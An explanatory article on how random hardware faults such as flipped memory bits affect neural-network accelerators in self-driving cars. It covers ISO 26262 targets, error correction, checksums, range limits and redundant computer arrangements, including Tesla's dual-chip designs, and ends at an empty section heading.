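Every floating-point number between −2 and 2 has a 0 as its top exponent bit. Most values inside a neural network are close to zero, so flipping that bit usually makes a small number enormous. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks a larger number almost to zero, which tends to do less harm.

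### From a flipped bit to a missed truck

Suppose the 0.5 is an activation, an intermediate result that one layer of a network passes to the next. A flip in the lowest fraction bit disappears in later rounding. If the sign bit flips, the value may then pass through a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network loses one weak feature. A pooling step, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, may discard the changed number.

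A value of 1.7 × 10^38 passes through the ReLU unchanged, and max pooling keeps it because it is the largest. If the next layer has 3 × 3 filters and 64 output channels, the value affects 9 × 64 = 576 results. After one more such layer, it affects a 5 × 5 area in every channel. These huge numbers drown out the features that identified a truck, and the network may misclassify the truck or miss it.

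In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) found that a single flipped bit could make a network classify a truck as a bird. They simulated accelerators running four image-recognition networks in six number formats. For each storage element, they ran 3,000 simulations, flipping one random bit in each, and checked whether the network's top answer changed. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the ReLU and pooling steps removed about 84% of the errors before the last layer.

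The number format strongly affected how often a bit flip changed the network's answer. With a 32-bit format that reserved 21 bits for the whole-number part, 7.19% of flips in the arithmetic circuits changed AlexNet's answer. The share was about 240 times lower with a 32-bit format that reserved only five bits for that part, because a flip could no longer produce such large values. Choosing a format with just enough range for the network therefore provides some protection without extra hardware.

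The effect of a bit flip also depends on where it occurs. An error in a multiplier usually affects one calculation, while an error in a buffer affects every calculation that reads the value. For one network, Li and colleagues estimated 3.9 FIT for the buffers that hold filter weights and 0.004 FIT for all the arithmetic circuits together. A wrong weight in main memory can last even longer, since the network uses it for every frame until the computer corrects or reloads it.

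Failing to detect a vehicle often affects safety, but not always. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights 18,356 times and added errors to what the car perceived in 9,661 of those runs. Missed detections, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. They altered the perception results directly, so their figures apply to errors that have already reached the network's output.

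### The numerical targets of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 sets three metrics for random hardware faults. Two measure the share of faults the design handles, and the third limits the rate of dangerous failures.

The single-point fault metric covers faults that can violate a safety goal by themselves, either because nothing guards against them or because the protection misses them. If λ is the failure rate of all the safety-related hardware and λs is the rate of these faults, the metric is:

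1 − λs/λ

The latent fault metric covers hidden faults that become dangerous only in combination with another one. An example is a broken error detector, which does no harm until there is an error to detect. With λh as the rate of such faults, the metric is:

1 − λh/(λ − λs)

| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 90% |
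| Overall rate of failures that violate a safety goal | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The values for ASIL B are recommendations. For ASIL D, a design has to meet both the percentage targets and the limit on the overall failure rate, which becomes harder as the hardware grows. If the hardware has a total failure rate of 2,000 FIT and its protection misses 1% of those failures, the single-point fault metric is 99%, but the remaining 20 FIT is twice the limit of 10 FIT.

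Researchers often apply the limit of 10 FIT to the driving chip alone. The limit covers all the hardware that can violate the same safety goal, including sensors and brake electronics, so the chip's share must be less than 10 FIT.

### How far an unprotected chip is from the target

Tesla's 2019 accelerators have 32 megabytes of memory each, so two of them have 64 megabytes, or 512 megabits. At an assumed 500 FIT per megabit, that much unprotected memory would have a rate of 512 × 500 = 256,000 FIT.

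A more realistic figure is 20.49 FIT per megabit, which Li and colleagues extrapolated from measurements on older chips to the 16-nanometre generation. At that rate, the same memory has about 10,500 FIT, or one flip in about 11 years of continuous running in a single car. A million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about ten flips a day in total. If every flip is dangerous, even this rate is about a thousand times the ASIL D target.

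Soft error rates vary with the chip and with where it operates. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists the rates caused by neutrons and alpha particles separately for each chip generation, and AMD supplies a tool that adjusts the total for the operating environment. Narasimham and colleagues found that, as transistors shrank, the susceptibility of each bit rose between the 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations, then fell between 5 and 3. A new chip can still have more bit flips in total if it has much more memory.

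### Do neural networks tolerate faults by nature?

Neural networks tolerate noisy images and rounded numbers, so they could plausibly tolerate flipped bits too. If they tolerated nearly all flipped bits, the thousandfold gap would close without further protection.

Neural networks can tolerate small errors in their values. Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, corrupted 10% of the values in five image-recognition networks that used 16-bit numbers. When they flipped one of the four lowest bits in each chosen value, average accuracy stayed at about 80%. Flips in high-order bits lowered it to 55% and flips in the sign bit to 46%.

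The damage also varied between layers. Corrupting 1% of the values in AlexNet's second layer alone lowered the network's accuracy by 58 percentage points, averaged over several kinds of fault. Debnath and colleagues used such measurements to decide which of two accelerators should run each layer. At the 10% corruption rate, this raised average accuracy from 47.5% to 57.3%, but increased running time by 2.4% and energy use by 3.3%.

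This experiment is weak evidence about cars. AlexNet has 61 million weights, so corrupting 10% of them means about six million errors at once, while a real chip would usually have one. At a corruption rate of 1%, the gain was only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The experiment also used mathematical models of accelerators. It is more useful for finding the layers that most need protection than for predicting how often a car would fail.

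Tests with one bit flip at a time are more realistic. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) compiled such tests in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* and called convolutional networks, the usual type for images, "naturally highly resilient". In the tests with numerical results, 0.09% to 1.6% of errors changed the network's output.

Multiplying those percentages by the 64-megabyte memory's 10,500 FIT gives about 10 to 170 FIT. This estimate is rough because several of the tests altered a neuron's output instead of a memory cell. It suggests that natural tolerance cuts the failure rate by at least 98% but still fails to meet ASIL D in almost every case. Even the lowest result, just under 10 FIT, leaves almost none of the ASIL D limit for the rest of the car.

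Some networks tolerate bit flips much less well. In the 2017 experiments, about 70% of flips in the main buffer changed the answer of ConvNet, a small five-layer network, compared with 0.16% for AlexNet. Language models may also be more fragile than image networks. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strix* that a three-billion-parameter model's predictions quickly got worse once the error rate exceeded 5 in 10 billion. Results for image networks are therefore a poor basis for judging the fault tolerance of driving models that reason in language.

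### Why the rest of the driving software hides errors

A wrong network output must pass through the rest of the driving software before it can affect the car. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated roads, using a tool called DriveFI on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu.

Researchers first made 2,400 random bit flips in a graphics processor running NVIDIA's driving software. About 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and none caused a hazard. The software calculated new commands many times a second, so a correct command soon replaced a wrong one. Tracking objects, combining data from several sensors and smoothing commands also reduced the effect. In many scenes, the road was clear enough that a brief error did not matter.

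Even if 2,400 trials produce no hazards, the true hazard rate could be as high as 3/2,400, or 1 in 800, at 95% confidence, by the statistical rule of three. The trials may also miss hazards because random bit flips are unlikely to hit the few moments when the car has almost no room for error.

DriveFI therefore searched for those moments. For each frame it calculated a safety margin:

δ = distance to the nearest obstacle − distance needed to stop

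A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of a system influence each other, then predicted how a given fault would change the car's motion. The tool selected faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or less. In one example, another car cut in at motorway speed and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collided.

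Each of three urban scenarios had 98,400 possible faults, and simulating all of them for one scenario would have taken 615 days. The search took less than four hours and selected 561 faults. When Jha and colleagues simulated these, 460 caused a hazard, and 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The hazards occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes, typically when the software had just registered a pedestrian or the car had just begun to brake.

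The 460 hazards do not give a failure rate for real chips, because in this part of the study the researchers set an output such as the throttle to an extreme value, which a random bit flip would rarely do. They did show that one error lasting a single frame can cause a hazard. Longer errors are harder for the software to tolerate. In the random tests, some objects stayed misclassified for up to eight frames, about a second at the 7.5 frames per second used there.

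### Error-correcting memory, lockstep and self-tests

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each word of data. The usual version corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two flipped bits. Each check bit records whether a group of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. The first group has the positions whose binary number ends in 1, the second has those with a 1 in the next place, and so on. If only the first two checks fail, the wrong bit is at position 0011, or 3. One more check bit covers the whole word. If that check passes while any of the others fail, two bits have flipped, and the memory can report the error but not correct it.

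Guan and colleagues give the number of check bits needed for error correction in an n-bit word as log2(n + 1), rounded up, plus one. A 64-bit word needs eight check bits, which add 12.5% to the memory, while an 8-bit word needs five, which add 62.5%. Error correction therefore suits large memories better than the small buffers beside each multiplier, where the chip reads only a few bits at a time.

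Three or more flips in one word can defeat the code. A single particle can flip bits in neighbouring cells, so designers usually spread the bits of each word across the chip. Regularly reading and correcting the whole memory also prevents separate flips from accumulating.

Error-correcting memory can't detect a wrong multiplication. For ordinary processor cores, a common solution is lockstep, in which two cores run the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. If the outputs differ, one of the cores has a fault, but the comparison can't identify which. An annex to ISO 26262 lists lockstep among the methods that can reach high coverage, which means detecting about 99% of faults. Lockstep takes at least twice the area and power of a single core, so designers tend to reserve it for small cores that supervise the chip or send commands to the car.

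Lockstep is less attractive for a neural-network accelerator because the accelerator is much larger, and because a bit-by-bit comparison would flag the many errors that ReLU and pooling would have removed. Duplicating the whole computer is another option.

Self-tests take little extra hardware. When the car starts, and at intervals while it drives, the chip runs calculations with known answers. These tests can find a stuck bit or a worn-out multiplier. The same annex lists software tests as having medium coverage, about 90%. A self-test misses an error from a particle strike if the error appears and disappears between two tests. Self-tests are particularly useful for finding latent faults, such as a lockstep comparator that has stopped reporting differences.

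Designers can also strengthen individual storage circuits (latches). A triplicated latch takes 3.5 times the area and cuts the error rate by a factor of a million, while a simpler design takes 15% more area and cuts the rate by a factor of 6.3. Li and colleagues estimated that a mixture of designs, chosen to protect the bits where errors do the most damage, could reduce latch errors a hundredfold for 20% to 25% more latch area.

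### Limits on activation values

The worst bit flips produce enormous numbers, so a simple defence is to cap the values that a layer can pass on. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that does this automatically. Ranger runs the network on training data, records the largest activation in each layer and uses that value as the limit. If the largest recorded value is 20, an activation of 1.7 × 10^38 becomes 20. The capped value is still wrong, but the network can often still produce the correct output. Errors can also grow between two activation functions, so Ranger adds limits to selected operations there.

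In tests on eight networks, Ranger reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% for image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% for driving networks. In one run, a bit flip changed the predicted steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger's limits restored it to 156.91°. Ranger added about 0.5% to calculation time and did not reduce accuracy when there were no faults. The limits rarely affect normal operation; in one network, only 5 of 50,000 test cases produced a value above them.

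These are good results for so little overhead, but about one fault in 40 still corrupted the output of a driving network. The rates without protection are also far above those in the 2025 compilation by Li and colleagues, so a manufacturer can't rely on a tolerance figure from a different network and chip. Chen and colleagues assumed that the memory already had error correction and tested only faults in the calculations.

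Range limits are least useful when a fault produces a value within the normal range. In the 8-bit occupancy network studied by Que and colleagues, each step in the most difficult layer represents about 0.25. A bit flip that turns 3 steps into 67 changes the value from about 0.75 to 17, which is still below the layer's limit of 32. Compact number formats prevent enormous errors but make the remaining ones harder to recognise. Li and colleagues had the same problem in 2017 with a detector that flagged unusually large values. It caught 92.5% of harmful faults on average, but they left out two narrow-range formats because errors in them rarely stood out.

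### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a few additional sums can check the result. Take the product C = A × B, with the rows of each matrix in square brackets:

A = [1, 2], [3, 4]

B = [5, 6], [7, 8]

C = [19, 22], [43, 50]

Adding the rows of A gives [4, 6]. Multiplying this by B gives [62, 72], which matches the column totals of C, as it should (19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72). Adding the columns of B gives [11, 15]. Multiplying A by this gives [41, 93], which matches the row totals of C.

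If the 64s bit of 43 flips, the chip stores 107. The first column then adds up to 126 instead of 62, and the second row to 157 instead of 93. Both totals are too high by 64, so the error must be where that column and row cross. The chip subtracts 64 there to restore 43 without repeating the multiplication.

For two-by-two matrices, the checks take as many multiplications as the product itself. For n-by-n matrices, the product takes n³ multiplications and the checks add 2n², or 2/n as many. At n = 128, the checks add only 1.6%.

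The method has two weak points. Floating-point rounding makes the totals differ slightly even without a fault, so the checker has to ignore small differences. And if a bit in B flips before the chip calculates the checksums, the totals will still match even though the answer is wrong.

*Strix* deals with the second problem by checking data in the accelerator's memory as well. Guan and colleagues added error correction to the control registers, checksums to the memory and the matrix multiplier, and separate checks to the other functions. The outputs of a softmax function, for example, must add to 1. Where they found no such simple rule, they used redundant copies of the circuit.

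The researchers built the design on programmable chips, using an open-source accelerator, and injected both transient and permanent faults. It detected more than 99% of errors with 8-bit numbers and, except at extreme fault rates, more than 97% with floating-point numbers. It corrected over 95% of errors at the fault rates they considered typical. The slowest check took 0.67 microseconds.

The accelerator protected with *Strix* took 1.04 times as long on average as the unprotected one. Tripling the matrix multiplier and taking a majority vote took 1.83 to 3.68 times as long. A network that normally needs 80 milliseconds would therefore take 83 with *Strix* and at least 146 with triplication, so only *Strix* would meet a 100-millisecond deadline. The comparison somewhat disadvantages triplication, because every method had to fit in the same chip area. A larger chip could run three full-size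 copies of the multiplier at once, but would use far more power.

The large 8-bit version of *Strix* added 8.7% to the accelerator's area and 16.8% to its power. If the protection raised power by the same percentage in Tesla's 2019 computer, it would add about 2.5 watts to the 15 watts that the computer's accelerators use.

Detecting 99% of errors still leaves 105 of the 10,500 FIT, which is above the ASIL D target. But if the network naturally tolerates most of the undetected errors and only 1% change its output, about 1 FIT remains, which meets the target. ISO 26262 allows engineers to count harmless faults as safe if they can justify the share. They would have to show, on the car's own network and chip, that the errors the checksums miss are no more harmful than the rest.

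Correcting corrupted values doesn't help if the chip stops working. In the random tests by Jha and colleagues, 7.35% of bit flips made the driving software crash or hang, nearly four times as many as changed a command. A watchdog can detect the missing output, but something else then has to drive the car.

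## Backup computers: how two or more chips share the job

Backup systems in cars only have to handle a single fault, because a car can usually reach a safe state faster and more easily than an aircraft (Schorn, 2021, *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*). Designers have four main ways to handle that fault, which differ in cost and in the failures they cover.

### Two computers that compare answers

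Suppose two identical chips process the same camera frame. One calculates that the car should brake at full force, and the other that it should drive on. At least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one. Always choosing the stronger braking would be unsafe, because needless full braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision.

When two chips disagree, the car can discard the frame and wait for the next one. Tesla's engineers were asked about this at Hot Chips in 2019 and, according to AnandTech, replied that the frame rate is high and that a dropped frame does not affect performance. This works for a flipped bit that disappears by the next frame. If the chips still disagree 20 frames later, the car needs other evidence of which one is faulty, such as a failed memory check, or it has to treat both as unreliable. A pair that shuts down when its answers differ is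 only fail-safe, so a driverless car needs another computer to bring it to a stop.

The comparison of the chips' outputs also has to tolerate small differences. In 2022, Jha, Cui and colleagues ran two copies of a driving program on separate processors in simulation (*Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*). The outputs differed slightly even without a fault, so they trained a detector to flag only unusual differences. It caught 84% of the dangerous runs, but only 18% of the runs it flagged were dangerous. Most of its alarms would have interrupted a trip for an error that the driving software would have handled safely.

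Their alternative, DiverseAV, ran both copies on one computer and gave them alternate frames. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene but differ in many bits, so a damaged circuit tends to affect the two copies differently. DiverseAV caught 87% of the dangerous runs, and 87% of the runs it flagged were dangerous. It used twice the memory but hardly any extra computing time, because each copy processed only half the frames.

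The experiment included only 37 dangerous runs with GPU faults, and the driving program used about 15% of the GPU. Today's much larger driving models may not be able to skip every second frame safely. Both copies also depend on the same chip, so DiverseAV can raise an alarm but needs a separate backup to act on it.

### A main computer with a standby

In the second arrangement, called one-out-of-two with diagnostics, the main computer drives the car and checks itself with error-correcting memory, self-tests and a watchdog. If these checks find a fault, a standby computer takes over. The checks identify which computer is faulty, so there is no tie to break, but if they miss a fault, the faulty computer keeps driving the car.

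A hot standby runs all the time and can take over at once, but it uses extra power. A cold standby has to load its software first. At an assumed 2 gigabytes a second, loading the reduced 18.3-gigabyte Alpamayo 1.5 model takes about 9 seconds. In that time, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers about 270 metres.

The car also has to check that its standby computer works. If both computers have a failure rate of 1,000 FIT and nobody tests the standby, the chance that it has already failed after 5,000 hours is about 0.5%. At that point, the rate at which the main computer fails with no working standby is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 FIT. A full test of the standby before each one-hour trip lowers that rate to at most 0.001 FIT.

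A cheaper version uses two computers that each do their own work and have some spare capacity. In *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems*, Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues put a small proxy circuit between the computers and the devices they control. The proxy stores the latest state of the safety-critical task. If one computer stops responding, the proxy sends that state to the other, which drops less important work and runs a basic version of the task.

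The prototype detected the failure, started the backup function and restored its state within 5 milliseconds. That function was a small controller with 256 bits of state, whereas driving software that tracks dozens of road users has to transfer far more. The design also covers only computers that fail completely, not ones that keep running and calculate wrong results.

### Two-out-of-three voting

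With three computers, a simple circuit called a voter can follow the majority. If p is the probability that one computer fails during a trip, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is:

3p² − 2p³

At a failure rate of 1,000 FIT (1,000 failures per billion hours), a computer has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during an hour of driving. If a car has three such computers and they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about 3 × 10^-12. If only one fails, the car can identify it by comparing the three outputs, without any self-diagnosis, and continue its trip.

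After one computer fails, however, the remaining two can compare answers but can't break a tie. The design also needs electricity, cooling and space for three full computers. The voter has to be reliable too, so designers keep it simple and often duplicate it.

### A smaller computer that can only stop the car

The fourth arrangement pairs a full driving computer with a small one that can only bring the car to a stop. The small computer doesn't need to follow a route or handle a junction, so it can run simpler software, which engineers can test more thoroughly. It is also cheaper and uses less power, but every failure of the main computer ends the trip.

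| Arrangement | If one computer goes silent | If one computer gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two that compare | The other has no partner to check it | The car notices but can't tell which is wrong |
| Main computer and standby | The standby drives | The standby drives if the diagnosis finds the fault |
| Two out of three | The other two drive | The other two outvote it |
| Full computer and smaller backup | The backup stops the car | The backup stops the car if a checker notices |

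### Splitting a safety grade

A backup can also make a strict safety grade easier to reach. Under ISO 26262, developers can split one requirement between two independent parts and build each part to a lower grade, a method called ASIL decomposition. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the grades of the two parts must add up to the original grade. An ASIL D requirement can become B + B, C + A or D + QM. Developers write B(D) for a part built to grade B under a D requirement.

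Splitting an ASIL D requirement between two parts is attractive because a large neural-network chip and its software are very hard to develop to ASIL D. To meet the requirement to avoid needless full braking, a developer could build the main computer to B(D) and add a separate monitor, also B(D), that can block a braking command. Each part must be able to satisfy the requirement alone. The monitor might also block braking needed to save a pedestrian's life, so the developer has to analyse the requirement to brake when necessary as well.

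Decomposition is valid only if the parts are independent, meaning they have neither common-cause nor cascading failures. Two copies of a program on identical chips share the same programming errors, so duplicating a program doesn't lower the grade it needs. Decomposition also doesn't relax the targets for random hardware faults.

### What a 2% share of common failures does

Take two computers that each fail at 1,000 FIT, or once per million hours, and a car that needs 10 seconds to stop after the first failure. The rate at which both fail independently within that time follows in three steps:

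- One of the two fails first at a rate of 2 × 10^-6 per hour.
- The other fails within the next 10 seconds with a probability of 10^-6 × 10/3,600, or about 2.8 × 10^-9.
- Multiplying the two gives about 6 × 10^-15 per hour.

A billion cars that each drive for an hour a day would have one such double failure in about 500 years.

Now suppose that 2% of each computer's failures come from a cause that disables both. The joint rate is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 FIT, twice the ASIL D limit. The same billion cars would lose both computers about 7,300 times a year. Adding a third identical computer wouldn't lower this rate if the same cause disables all three.

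The computers stay below 10 FIT only if fewer than 1% of failures affect both of them. If the sensors, brakes and steering use up nine-tenths of the limit, the computers have 1 FIT left, and the share has to be below 0.1%. The share is hard to establish because such failures are rare and depend on how the car is built. When Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues compared architectures in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (2026), they assumed 12.5% and tried values from 5% to 20%, so 2% is optimistic by comparison.

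### Shared parts from the battery to the wheels

Electrical power is the most obvious shared part. Each computer needs its own supply, and the two supplies should draw on separate batteries or circuits. A brief dip in voltage can be worse than a complete loss. *SafeDM* describes how a dip can affect two cores in the same way when they are in the same state, so that both make the same error and comparing them reveals no difference. The SafeDM circuit measures how much the data and instructions in the two cores differ, which indicates when the comparison can be trusted.

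Cameras can create the same dependence. Tesla's 2019 computer powered four of its cameras from one supply and four from the other, and sent all the images to both chips, according to AnandTech. If one supply fails, both chips lose the same four cameras and have only the other four to work with. The design therefore depends on the overlap between cameras, especially at the front.

Even if two computers have separate power supplies, a single leak or collision can disconnect both if their cables run through one connector. Sharing a coolant pump can also make both chips fail, but more slowly. If the pump stops, the chips slow down and eventually shut off, but temperature sensors can give enough warning for a controlled stop.

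The brakes and steering need backups as well. If a car's only brake controller has a failure rate of 100 FIT, the car will lose its brakes at least that often, no matter how many computers it has. A human driver can usually still brake through a mechanical or hydraulic link from the pedal. An empty robotaxi needs a second device that can apply the brakes and a second motor or motor winding for the steering. The backup computer can stop the car safely only if these devices have power and it has its own data connection to them.

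### Tesla's two chips

Tesla's computers show that software can use up a backup that the hardware provides. The best evidence about the original plan is first-hand, from 2019 slides by Bannon and colleagues that list two redundant chips, redundant power supplies and overlapping camera views with redundant paths. The slides don't cover how the chips cooperate. According to AnandTech's notes, which are also the source for the comparison of plans, one chip acts as the master and the other validates its actions. The notes are a reporter's paraphrase, written during the talk.

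When asked whether the two chips shared the load, the engineers said the software team could use them "either way", though they had designed the pair primarily for safety.

Customers' cars don't seem to have used the second chip for driving at first. An owner who analyses Tesla's software under the name "green" found that the second chip ran a "do nothing" loop until version 2019.40.50.1, when it began starting a full copy of the Autopilot software. Teslarati's *Tesla starts activating HW3's Autopilot Dual Redundancy in latest update* reported the finding but called automatic takeover a theory, because Tesla had not explained the system. A working backup needs software that starts on the second chip, but this alone does not show that the chip could take over in traffic.

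By late 2023, according to green, Tesla was running some new networks on the second half, and if either half failed, Full Self-Driving, Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, could still display the surroundings but could no longer drive. Electrek's *Tesla needs to come clean about HW3* (2024), which reports this, is an opinion article that is very critical of Tesla and includes no comment from the company. Green's account deserves some weight because green has direct access to the software and published the first images of this computer in 2019. But it is one person's account, and the article describes no test in which anyone disabled half the computer in a moving car.

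The account is plausible, since the engineers had said that load sharing was possible and the networks were outgrowing the hardware. Giving up the backup for more computing power can be reasonable in a car with a supervising driver, because the extra power may prevent more accidents than a rarely needed backup would. It would be unacceptable in a car without a driver. According to Electrek's *Tesla quietly starts shipping Model Y with new AI4.5 computer* (2026), Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace these computers. His statement is consistent with a shortage of computing power but doesn't confirm the loss of the backup.

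The next computer, AI4, also has two halves. TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus* reports Tesla's claim that AI4 has full fail-over redundancy, meaning that both chips run the same tasks and check each other in real time, and either can take over immediately if the other has an error. *Tesla AI4 Chip Explained*, a page by the Tesla accessories seller BASENOR, traces the claim to a post by Tesla's AI team on February 20, 2026.

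The TeslaMagz article is weak evidence because the enthusiast site paraphrases the company and gives no test results, takeover times or explanation of how the computer decides which chip is wrong. If both chips do run the same tasks, Tesla's driving networks have to fit on one of them. With each larger network, Tesla then faces the same choice it reportedly faced with the older computer.

The answer matters more for AI4 because Tesla plans to use it in the first Cybercabs, its purpose-built robotaxis, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla's powerful new AI5 chip*. A convincing test would repeatedly cut power to one chip while the car is moving at speed, in different traffic, and record what the car does.

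Electrek reported that some buyers of new Tesla Model Ys in late 2025 and early 2026 found a computer labelled "AP45", which may have three chips, based on green's reading of the firmware. Tesla had not announced the computer. A third chip could break a tie between the other two or run larger networks, but the number of chips alone doesn't show which use Tesla intended.

### A short circuit on a shared board

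In January 2025 Tesla recalled up to 239,382 vehicles with AI4 computers. According to NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Fail/FMVSS 111* (2025), the computer's circuit board could short and cut off the rear-view camera image. The recall covered Model 3 and Model S cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, and Model X and Model Y cars from 2023 to 2025.

The order in which the car powered up the computer caused the short. Tesla's *Loss of Rearview Camera Display Recall* says that the short could affect the "primary and/or secondary power component" and occurred in a small percentage of the affected vehicles. A software update changed the power-up sequence from December 2024. Cars that had already had a short, or stress that might lead to one, needed a new computer.

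Tesla's workshop instructions, *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025), list four alerts, any one of which requires replacing the whole computer. Two concern electronic fuses labelled autopilot 1 and autopilot 2, and the other two concern camera power supplies labelled A and B.

A single error in the power-up sequence could therefore damage a primary power component, a secondary one or both. This is the kind of shared cause that the 2% calculation describes, and using separate components on the same board did not rule it out. However, the documents mention only the loss of the camera image and don't report that any car lost both driving chips or its driving functions. The short also happened while the computer was starting up, when the car would normally be parked.

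### How other companies divide the work

Waymo says its robotaxis have a second computer that runs in the background and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. A robotaxi company can accept an interrupted trip more easily than a carmaker can, because it can send another car for the passengers and send staff to collect the stranded one.

NVIDIA's Hyperion 10, a reference design that carmakers can adapt for Level 4, has two Thor computers. Two computers of equal size can check each other, serve as main computer and standby, or share one large workload. As with Tesla, the question is therefore whether the car can still stop safely if one computer fails, which depends on the software each carmaker installs.

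Mobileye, which makes chips and software for driver assistance and automated driving, splits the sensors into two channels. One builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras alone, and the other from radar and lidar. This offers some protection against errors that a second chip would repeat. For example, low sun may blind the cameras while the radar still detects the car ahead. The two channels don't automatically protect against computer failure, because both could run on hardware that shares a power supply.

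Athos Silicon, a spin-off from Mercedes-Benz, puts the redundancy inside a single chip package. Its first product, Polaris, has two large identical chiplets (small chips that work together as one), each with its own memory. A third, smaller chiplet compares their results. If they differ, it uses data about the frames and the state of the two chiplets to choose which result to use, according to heise online's *Athos Silicon*. This can break a tie without a third full computer, but the small chiplet does not calculate its own answer, so it may have little basis for choosing if neither large chiplet shows signs of a fault.

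When Athos presented Polaris at Hot Chips in 2025, the chip was not yet in production, and a test car was running an emulator instead. The company intends Polaris for Level 3 and plans a larger version, Northstar, with eight large chiplets for Level 4. Athos also bonds the chiplets to their carrier without solder balls, which can break off after years of vibration, so the design should reduce one kind of random hardware fault. The chiplets still share a package, so overheating or a power problem there could affect all of them.

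### A numerical comparison

Drago and colleagues compared four architectures for a Level 4 motorway system by calculating how likely each was to end in a safe stop or a dangerous state:

- Three-way voting uses three computers with different software and two simple voters.
- The monitor-and-fallback design has a driving computer, a separate monitor and a fallback computer that constantly prepares a stop. Any single failure triggers an emergency response.
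- The two-layer design has a main computer and a fallback, each with its own checker. The main layer can keep driving after the fallback layer fails.
- AD-EYE has a main computer that must stay within limits set by a supervisor, and a fallback computer whose output nothing checks.

In the model, each complex part fails at 10,000 FIT and each simple one at 1,000. When a complex part fails, it stops sending output 70% of the time and sends wrong output the other 30%. If no computer can drive, the car carries out a stored stopping manoeuvre, which works 85% of the time.

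The two-layer design was the safest overall over periods of up to 35,000 hours. Voting kept cars running longest if its three computers seldom disagreed without a fault. When such disagreements happened about once in 10,000 hours, voting became the worst design both for safety and for keeping cars running, because each disagreement triggered the stored manoeuvre.

The ranking changed when the researchers let the model run until every car had stopped or reached a dangerous state. AD-EYE then ended safely most often, followed by the monitor-and-fallback design. Both stop the car after early failures, whereas voting and the two-layer design keep it driving with failed parts, which leaves it more exposed to the next failure.

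The results for the longest periods hardly apply to private cars. A car driven an hour a day takes 96 years to reach 35,000 hours, though a robotaxi driven 15 hours a day takes just over six. The model also leaves out repairs, while a real operator would take a car with a failed computer out of service. Without repairs, failed parts stay in the car for years, and independent failures have time to accumulate. This may explain why changing the share of common-cause failures hardly affected how many cars ended safely, although that share determines the result of the 10-second calculation.

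More usefully for designers, changing the success rate of the stored stopping manoeuvre had the greatest effect on AD-EYE and the monitor-and-fallback design, which rely on it most. Designs that stop the car at the first sign of trouble therefore need a very reliable stopping manoeuvre. Drago and colleagues did not check their model against real systems, and they present the numbers as a guide to the trade-offs, not as predictions. Two of the five work for TTTech Auto, a supplier to the car industry.

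### Identical software and the cost of diversity

Two copies of the same network that receive the same frame will make the same mistake, such as missing a pedestrian. The usual remedy is diversity, the use of different programs, networks, sensors or chips. Some airliners carry three computers with different processor architectures, according to heise online. Athos uses identical large chiplets, which is cheaper, but a design error in the chiplet could affect both.

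Separately written programs can still fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of notes on the safety of automated vehicles, lists an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Several programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because different students made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

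Neural networks are likely to have a similar weakness. Two networks with different designs may both fail to recognise a wheelchair user at night if they learned from the same recordings and those recordings contain few such examples. Using different types of sensor helps, but fog can impair both cameras and lidar.

Mistakes shared by both channels make joint failures more frequent, just as shared hardware faults do. Suppose each of two channels makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and each mistake matters for one second. If the mistakes were independent, they would overlap about once in 180 billion hours. If 1% of them occurred in both channels at once, both would be wrong together once in a million hours.

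Diverse systems are expensive to develop because a carmaker has to train, test and update two of them. If the chips differ, it also has to adapt and time its software on each. Diverse systems also disagree when neither has a fault, for example about whether to pass a cyclist now or wait. At the highest disagreement rate that Drago and colleagues considered, one per 10,000 hours, a million cars driving for an hour a day would make about 100 unnecessary emergency stops a day, compared with one a day at a rate of one per million hours.

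## What the car does after a failure: handover, safe stop and remote help

After a backup computer takes over, it has to stop the car without causing a crash. It has to check which parts of the car still work, warn the driver if there is one, choose a manoeuvre those parts can carry out, and secure the car once it has stopped.

### From fault to standstill

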